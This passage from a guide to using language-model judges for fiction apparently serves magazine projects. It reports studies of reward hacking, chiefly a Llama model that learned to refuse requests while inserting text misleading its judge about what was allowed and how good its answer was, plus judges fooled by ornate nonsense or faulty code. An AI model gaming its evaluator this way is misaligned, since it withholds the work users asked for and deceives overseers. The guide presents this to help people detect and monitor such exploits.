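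With these values, quality peaks where d equals α/2β, at about 43 drafts, while the judge's score for the winner keeps rising. The curve is so flat around the peak that a project choosing among 16 or 64 openings would lose little quality. But the position of the peak depends heavily on the judge. If β is 0.6, quality peaks at about 4 drafts, and the winner of 64 is worse than a draft picked at random. If β is 0.15, quality peaks at about 180,000 drafts.

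A project can estimate its own curve by having the editor rate the winners of batches of different sizes. Dividing the formula by d gives the straight line α − βd. If winners of 4 drafts beat the average by 0.61 and winners of 16 beat it by 0.80, the divided values are 0.76 and 0.59, and the line through them has α = 1 and β = 0.3. Real ratings are noisy, so three or four batch sizes and many briefs would be safer than two points.

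Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts produces a divergence of only 5.9, but training has no such limit and can go much further. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d), to reinforcement learning, and it also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

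### Judges that reason before scoring

On fixed tests of creative writing, the evidence is mixed on whether judges do better when they write out their reasons. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to game. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a model's opinion as the truth. This "gold-standard" judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9.

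Liu and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of the latter had learned by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Each judge's scores served as the reward for training small language models for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

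| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (alpha) | Policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Gamed the judge |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 0.90 | Gamed the judge |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | Gamed the judge |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.86 | High gold-standard scores |
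| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.89 | High gold-standard scores |

An alpha of 0.86 occurred both with and without gaming, so agreement on a fixed test did not predict which judges the policies would game. Most policies trained on the judges without reasoning eventually scored close to 9 out of 9 with their own judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and let those scores peak higher. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

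A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with reasoning judges, learned to get high scores without doing what users asked. It declined each request and added text that misled the judge about what the request allowed and how good the response was. Its gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then shot up once it had adopted this strategy. The rise looked like success until Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target it, but the judge still gave high scores.

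The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. The Llama model won 89.6% of the time on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. Gemini 2.5 won 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 won 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the Llama model won only 39.1%. A second Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared responses instead of scoring them, won 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

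Policies trained from two Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark, so training does not always produce such an effective trick. All these judges are older than today's leading models, which may detect this one. But the experiment shows that a good score from a held-out model judge is not enough to establish that the writing is good. Someone who read ten of the Llama model's outputs would have noticed that they weren't stories.

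### High scores for nonsense

A simple way to look for such weaknesses is to give the judge bad writing that resembles good writing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, did this with OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

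The models consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated passage included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how the models assessed the argument. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who did not take part, doubts that people are very different from the models. A plain opening about a surveillance camera is also easy to beat, and some readers might prefer anything stranger. Still, an optimiser scored by such a judge could easily raise its score without telling a better story.

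Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and noticed afterwards that GPT had started calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognise them. If so, the published phrases became useless as a test. Later models still rated new nonsense highly. A project should therefore write its own nonsense controls and keep them private.

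A subtler control is to have the judge score deliberately damaged versions of good writing. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, weakened different features of literary passages and had a language model score the results. Damaging the structure lowered scores by 2.8 points and removing the voice lowered them by 2.3, but simplifying the vocabulary lowered them by only 0.41, with an uncertainty of 0.46. A judge like this could miss a gradual loss of precise words over many revisions. The model's stated reasons also did not always match its scoring, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the judge scored the draft for that reason.

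For the lighthouse story, a control set might contain five openings the editor loves, the same five with their sentences shuffled, and five pieces of ornate nonsense of the same length. The judge should rank the intact openings first. If it does so at the start of a project but not after someone changes its instructions, the change made the judge worse.

### A low slop score and bad prose

Even a transparent rule can reward bad writing. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes training a small model to avoid the habits of machine prose. The score was a weighted count, per 1,000 words, of habits including em dashes, lists of three and rhetorical questions with instant answers. The original model scored 121, and human writing usually scores below 15. In each round, a "teacher" version of the model wrote answers, and a new version learned from those that passed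 the checks.

The version from the second round scored 9.9 but wrote badly, in ways the detector had no rules against. Its opinion piece about a company's new customer database took no position, and its blog post about moving to a new city became a story about a family with a leaking flat. It cited a university study that doesn't exist. It also joined clauses with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original, because the teacher's instructions had recommended such joins and two rounds of imitation had amplified them.

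Kannike then added checks for whether an answer did what the prompt asked, such as whether an opinion piece stated a position early or an email opened with a greeting. The second-round version passed these checks 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the original model. Kannike trained another version on 161 answers that passed both the old and new checks. This version passed 80% of the time, and its slop score rose slightly to 12.5.

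That rise may be meaningless, because the same final model scored 10.2 in another run. The slop score therefore could not distinguish a version that did its task from one that often failed. The task checks could distinguish them, but the last round also trained on answers that had passed those checks, so the 80% figure is inflated. Kannike admits that the released model's voice is flat, and that it still invents names and places because every round rewarded concrete detail. No readers have compared the versions blind.

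### Do judges favour their own writing?

A judge might also prefer writing like its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than other models ranked the same answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text, and found that every judge favoured its own output to some degree. Several Qwen models also favoured related models.

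Other results are less uniform. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of the apparent favouritism was ordinary error. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't detect the mistake, and would pick a similar model's wrong answer for the same reason. Allowing for this cut the average self-preference on one set of maths problems by almost 99%, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

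*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) provides the closest evidence on fiction. Garg had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with the same character or from the same family.

When one model writes every draft, a judge's general preference for that model's writing does no harm, because it raises all the scores equally. That preference matters when the loop compares the model's drafts with drafts by a person or another company's model. A preference for particular habits is more dangerous. If the judge favours the writer's usual turns of phrase, it will give higher scores to the drafts that have the most of them, and training will make them more common. Using a judge from another company is an easy precaution, provided it agrees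 with the editor about as well as the original judge does.

### When the judge answers first

For tasks with right answers, one defence is to make the judge commit to its own answer before it sees a candidate, and accept the candidate only if the two match. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites earlier work in which a judge that reasoned step by step with the candidate already in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making the judge commit first cut this to 1.2%.

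Gozel tested the defence on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, in 12 rounds of eight, and the loop used the best two from each round to start the next. Half of a program's score came from tests the loop could use, and half from a model judge, normally Claude Opus 4.8. The table counts programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a set of hidden tests. Where it gives two numbers, they come from two runs.

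| Task | Judge | Ordinary judging | Judge answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Opus 4.8 | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Merging intervals | Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | 4 | 0 |
| Reading durations | Opus 4.8 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the winning program wrongly joined intervals that did not touch, and Opus quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks. When Gozel had the judges solve the task themselves, Opus succeeded in one of three attempts and Haiku in all three, which explains why Haiku, the cheaper judge, was harder to fool. Neither could solve the second task, and having the judge commit to an answer first made things worse there, because the loop rewarded programs for matching the judge's wrong answer. In one run, the programs ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's own solution.

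The perfect result on the first task may also be partly luck. Opus committed to one solution per run, and a judge that succeeds about one time in three could easily have committed to a wrong one.

Gozel leaves out subjective tasks, since a story opening has no correct answer to match. But the magazine can run a rough equivalent of the test of the judge's competence, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. It can ask the judge to write the opening that it would score highest, and show the result to the editor. If she finds it overwrought, a long search against that judge will probably produce overwrought openings too. A good result is weaker evidence, because the search may find openings that the judge would never have written.

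### What to monitor

The most useful monitor is a held-out judge that scores a sample of drafts at regular intervals but never influences the optimisation. For example, the held-out judge and the judge used for training could both compare openings from the model in training with openings from its starting version.

| Training step | Wins according to the training judge | Wins according to the held-out judge |
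|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 70% | 62% |
| 400 | 82% | 64% |
| 600 | 91% | 57% |

At step 400 the gap between the judges has widened, but the writing may still be improving. At step 600 the held-out judge's score has dropped by 7 points, which suggests the model has started to exploit the training judge. With 200 comparisons at each step, though, a drop that size could easily be chance. Repeating the check with 800 comparisons would make it fairly clear whether the drop is real. In best-of-n selection, the winner's curse alone produces some gap between the judges, but it doesn't make the held-out score fall.

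If the held-out judge's scores are used to choose which saved version to keep, that judge becomes part of the selection and is no longer held out. Liu and colleagues' Llama model also got high scores from GPT-4.1, so a person should read about twenty of the highest-scoring drafts at every check. A random sample can miss a trick that has only just appeared.

Judges can favour longer or shorter answers, depending on the task. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports on a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o changed 36.6% of its verdicts when the length of an answer changed, and 39.4% when an answer was rewritten as a comprehensive list. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks*, which uses the company's own benchmark, found that judges chose the shorter answer on average in 17 of 22 content tasks and the longer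 one in the other 5. For short promotional posts they preferred the longer answer, but for promotional messages for X they preferred the shorter one. The shorter answers may have been better, but the reversal shows why a project should test its own judge for length bias.

Judges can also miss problems when a rubric is long. In Liao, Nadeem and colleagues' *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), judges often found that a response broke a rule when they checked that rule alone, but passed the same response when the rule was part of a longer list. The inconsistency grew with the length of the list.

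| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's falls | The model is exploiting something that only the training judge likes | Have people compare new drafts blind with drafts from before the fall | Return to the earlier version and change the judge before continuing |
| Drafts grow or shrink steadily | Length bias | Trim pairs to equal length and judge them again | Set a length range and reject drafts outside it |
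| The same device appears in draft after draft | The judge overrates it, or the model has lost variety | Remove the device from 20 drafts and see whether their scores drop | Limit its use, and tell the judge to give no credit for it |
| Nonsense or damaged controls score well | The judge responds to the surface of the prose | Test several judges on new, private controls | Replace the judge, or use comparisons with work the editor likes |
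| Drafts contain remarks about their own quality or about the rules | The model has learned to influence the judge | Remove the remarks and judge the draft again | Reject such drafts before the judge sees them |
| Drafts pass the full rubric but fail single criteria | The judge is lenient with long lists | Check each criterion in a separate call | Shorten the rubric or keep the separate calls |
| A model's drafts win only with judges from its own family | Self-preference | Repeat the comparison with another company's judge | Use judges from several companies |
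| The slop score falls but the drafts ignore the brief | The score leaves out part of the task | Count how often drafts do what the brief asks | Require drafts to pass both checks |

Removing a device by hand is the most informative of these checks because it tests the cause directly. Suppose 14 of 20 new openings end with a one-line paragraph. If joining that line to the paragraph above lowers the judge's average score by half a point, and the editor sees no difference, the judge is rewarding the layout.

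### Panels and fresh judges

A panel dilutes any bias that its members don't share. If one of five judges overrates ornate openings by 2 points and the others don't, the panel's average is only 0.4 points too high, so an ornate opening gains much less than it would from that judge alone. Optimising against a panel therefore tends to exploit the errors that most of its members share.

Using judges from different companies is the best precaution, though they can share errors too. The Llama model was trained with a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen3, and its trick worked on both that judge and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, the Qwen3 judge had learned from another OpenAI model, so the two were not fully independent. Giving one model several roles is a weaker precaution. *Same-family LLM judge bias is real* (Kantamneni, 2026) describes a panel of four copies of Claude Opus that review proposals as a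 chief architect, a product chief, a critic and a researcher. The copies may look for different faults, but they probably have the same blind spots. Kantamneni began to question the design after reading research that found judges favour related models.

Disagreement within a panel can also be a useful warning. If four judges give an opening 6 and the fifth gives it 10, someone should read it before it is selected. Ranking drafts by their lowest score makes it harder for a trick that works on only one or two judges to succeed. But it also gives the strictest judge a veto, which may count against an unusual opening that the editor would have loved.

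Refreshing a judge means updating it with new examples, including drafts that exploited the old version. This usually repairs known faults. Meta's unslopping project, for instance, revised its instructions for writing rubrics until expert prose outscored machine-written prose. But the policy then trains against the new judge and can find new faults. Some known faults also survive a change of instructions, as Liu and colleagues found when their attempts to warn their judge failed. The refresh should also include ordinary good and bad drafts. If every recent example with a storm in it was an exploit, the new judge may learn to give any draft with a storm a lower score.

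To keep scores comparable, the old and new versions of the judge should both score the anchor drafts before the switch, and the held-out judge should stay the same throughout. If the held-out judge must change too, for example because its provider withdraws it, the old and new held-out judges should both be used in at least one check.

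## Testing the result with people

After selecting, revising or training, a magazine still needs to find out whether its readers prefer the result. In the final check, the target evaluator picks the better of a new opening and a rival, shown side by side without saying which is which. A program should randomise the order of the pairs and of the drafts within each pair.

The test has to use readers who gave no judgements during the optimisation. If the project built a method for writing openings, rather than optimising a single opening, the test also needs new briefs, because the method may work well only on the briefs used to develop it.

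### Choosing the rivals

The new opening is worth testing against three other texts. Comparing it with the starting draft shows whether the work improved. Comparing it with a single fresh attempt by the same model shows whether the optimisation was worth the effort. If it beats the starting draft 70% of the time but only ties with the fresh attempt, one more call to the model would have done as well. Comparing it with a good human example shows whether it is good enough to publish. Readers should not already know the human example. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, left famous authors' own passages out of their quality test because readers might recognise them or find them online.

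A test by Chakrabarty and colleagues shows the value of including a random edit in the comparison. Nine professional writers ranked the drafts from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The average rank was 2.26 for the first draft, 2.09 for a random edit and 1.58 for the edit the judge preferred out of 20. So a random edit achieved about a quarter of the improvement. Even that may overstate the benefit of random editing, because the judge had already removed any edits that it scored below the first draft.

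### How many comparisons

The number of independent comparisons needed to tell a true preference rate p from 50% is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally good drafts would wrongly find a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real preference of the assumed size four times in five. For a true preference of 60%, n = (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194 comparisons. A true preference of 70% requires 47, and one of 55% requires about 780. With 38 comparisons, the total in Meta's human check, the 95% margin is about 16 points either way, so an observed win rate of 60% is consistent with a true preference anywhere from 44% to 76%.

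Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates the number of comparisons needed for 90% power by dividing 2.63 by the square of the lead over 50%, so a 60% preference needs 263 comparisons. Lee suggests estimating the lead from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies 731 comparisons. But a pilot that small has a margin of error of 14 points. If the true rate were 70%, 66 comparisons would be enough, and if it were 50%, no number would be. Starting from the smallest lead that would matter to the magazine is safer. If the magazine can't collect enough comparisons to detect that lead, the report should describe the test as too small, as Lee recommends, and not conclude that the drafts are equally good.

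These numbers count only comparisons with a winner. In Writing-Zero's human test against the version without reinforcement learning, 106 of 166 comparisons were ties. At that rate, 194 wins or losses would take about 540 comparisons. Leaving out ties also makes a lead look larger, so the report should include them.

Each rival needs its own full set of comparisons. With three separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, so the team should name its main comparison in advance.

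### When choices are not independent

A reader who loves plain prose will tend to pick the plainer opening every time, so ten choices by one reader tell us less than one choice each by ten readers. If each reader makes m choices and any two of them have a correlation of a, then

effective sample size = number of choices / (1 + (m − 1) × a)

Twenty readers who make ten choices each produce 200 choices. If choices by the same reader have a correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to 200/1.9, or about 105, independent choices. A correlation this small means that, when two methods are evenly matched, two choices by the same reader favour the same method 55% of the time instead of 50%.

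Choices about the same texts are also related, because one pair may happen to include an unusually good opening. With R readers, T briefs, N choices in total, and correlations of a within readers and b within briefs, the effective sample size is

1 / (a/R + b/T + (1 − a − b)/N)

The table assumes that both correlations are 0.1 and that each brief has one pair of openings.

| Plan | Choices | Effective sample size |
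|---|---|---|
| 200 readers, all judging the same brief | 200 | 10 |
| 10 readers, each judging the same 20 briefs | 200 | 53 |
| 40 readers and 40 briefs, five choices per reader | 200 | 111 |
| 80 readers and 80 briefs, four choices per reader | 320 | 200 |

The last plan is large enough to detect a 60% preference. The first looks hopeless as a test of a method, but it can work if the magazine only wants to know whether subscribers prefer this lighthouse opening to the old one. The result then doesn't need to generalise to other briefs, so the b terms drop out and 200 readers give 200 independent choices. Likewise, if one editor is the target evaluator, the a terms drop out, and 47 pairs from 47 briefs are enough to detect a 70% preference.

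Studies have reached different conclusions about whether to add more texts or collect more ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items, with as many as 100 responses each, could make results more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

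*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the right design depends on the purpose of the test. By the formula, a fixed number of choices gives a better estimate of a win rate when it is spread over more briefs. But the magazine needs many readers for the same opening if it wants to learn how divided they are over it.

### What blind studies have found

Several recent studies asked people to choose between unlabelled human and machine writing. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from a summary of each premise. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. *The New York Times* ran an online quiz, which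 Chakrabarty and colleagues cite in support of their own results.

| Study | Text pairs | Readers | Share choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted models | 150 | 28 with MFA training | 26% |
| The same | 150 | General readers | 57% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, models trained on one author | 90 | 28 with MFA training | 58% |
| The same | 90 | General readers | 70% |
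| Klinge and colleagues | 10 | 101 | 67% |
| Haverals and Martin, unlabelled pairs | 30 | About a third of 556 | 55% |
| *New York Times* quiz | 5 | More than 86,000 | 54% |

The quiz has by far the most readers but provides the weakest evidence about AI writing in general. If choices about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, its five pairs give no more information than 50 independent choices, however many people take part, and the margin of error is about 14 points. *AI or Humans?* (2026) also notes that an AI picked the human passages, that some weren't especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them.

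Klinge and colleagues give a 95% interval of 62.6% to 71.0% for their result, but this treats all 505 votes as independent. If votes from the same reader or on the same story have a correlation of 0.1, the 505 votes carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 57% to 77%, which still leaves the AI stories clearly ahead.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' study has the strongest design. They registered their plan in advance, had three MFA-trained readers and about 20 general readers judge each pair, and accounted for multiple choices by the same reader when calculating uncertainty.

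How a study counts votes also affects its headline figure. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models worked from prompts. They counted each pair once, by the majority vote of three experts. The table counts individual choices instead, of which 26% went to the models and 74% to the human text. Majority voting tends to enlarge a lead. If three readers each independently choose a draft 60% of the time, it wins 65% of majority votes.

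Apart from the quiz, these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### Asking the same readers again

Readers should judge about a fifth of the pairs again a week or two later, with the positions swapped. Suppose the new openings win 65% of comparisons, and readers reverse 20% of their choices on the repeated pairs. To interpret the 65%, one has to assume something about the errors. One option is to assume, as in the editor's repeat test, that every choice independently matches the reader's lasting preference with the same probability q. A reversal rate of 20% again makes q 0.89. If t is the share of lasting preferences that favour the new opening, then

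win rate = tq + (1 − t)(1 − q)

which gives t = 69%. Noise has pulled the win rate towards 50%.

The same numbers also fit a model in which readers firmly prefer the new opening on 45% of pairs, firmly prefer the rival on 15%, and choose at random on the rest. The 65% is therefore the figure to report, with any corrected figure beside it and the model named. The first model's correction also widens the margin of error, from 6.6 to 8.5 points with an effective sample of 200, so it can't turn an unclear result into a clear one.

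### First impressions and lasting regard

Noise should produce about as many reversals towards the new opening as away from it. If 16 of 20 reversals go against the new opening, noise would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The opening probably made a good first impression that faded.

In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe such an effect in painting. They repeatedly showed people pictures by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, whose work critics deride as kitsch. Repeated viewing made people like the Kinkades less, but did not make them like the Millais paintings less. The study covered only two painters, so it is weak evidence about art in general and weaker still about stories, but rereading is easy to add to the second round.

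Quick choices seem to favour writing that is easy to read. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, general readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and specific images. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. One expert later worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier piece over the more unusual one.

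The result also depends on what readers are asked. Klinge and colleagues' readers enjoyed the AI stories more, but those who defined kitsch as emotionally charged writing called the AI story the kitschier one in 85% of ratings. A magazine that wants stories people remember should ask readers a week later which ones they remember.

### Recruiting readers

The specification already names the target evaluator, so the test should recruit from that group. Experts are a poor substitute for subscribers, as are crowd workers for an editor. Substitution is tempting because expert readers cost more. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA-trained readers $75 for ten quality comparisons, a rate at which 194 comparisons would cost about $1,500, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. People who built the system should not take part, since they may recognise the drafts, as the blogger in *On Slop*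 did.

Paid readers may also have an AI answer for them. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for two or three sentences explaining each choice, ran the explanations through an AI detector, and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them. They also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. These checks won't catch someone who lets a chatbot choose and then writes the explanation themselves, but they make cheating more work. A question about what happened in the story is a better attention check than a pair with an "obvious" winner, which could exclude people for unusual taste. The project should set these exclusion rules before anyone sees the results.

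Authorship labels can change which text judges choose. Haverals and Martin's readers chose the AI passage as the better match for a style 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The effect was larger for 13 AI judges, which chose the AI passage 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Authorship should therefore be hidden from a held-out model judge as well as from human readers.

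The effect is less certain when people read only one text. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people found identical writing less authentic and enjoyable if they believed AI had helped. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on ratings when 254 people each read one short AI story. On a 7-point scale, the story averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. The study was too small to rule out a modest penalty, and it left out 43 people who couldn't recall the label correctly. Labels did change readers' estimates of how long the story took to write, which were typically 148 minutes for a human and 6 for an AI. Hiding the author takes almost no effort, so there is no reason to risk a label affecting the ratings.

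### What to report

An honest report gives enough detail for others to judge how much of the result could come from luck or selection. It should count abandoned runs as attempts, because the best of five runs will look better than a typical one. The table shows what the magazine might write.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target evaluator | 80 subscribers who finished at least one story last year and had not judged earlier drafts |
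| Judge used in the loop | Model name, exact version and full instructions; matched the editor on 74% of 200 test pairs |
| Writing model | Model name, exact version, settings and prompt |
| Attempts | Eight drafts for each of 80 new briefs; two earlier versions of the method abandoned |
| Selection rule | The judge's favourite of the eight, then one round of critique; fixed before the test |
| Exclusions | Six readers, under rules written in advance |
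| Main result | Beat the starting draft in 198 of 320 blind comparisons (62%; 95% interval 55% to 69%) |
| Other results | Beat a single fresh attempt in 173 of 320 (54%; 47% to 61%) and a human example in 141 of 320 (44%; 37% to 51%) |
| Uncertainty | Intervals based on an effective sample of 200; readers reversed 20% of repeated choices |

In this example, the method clearly improved on the starting drafts, but the magazine can't yet tell whether it does better than asking the model once more.
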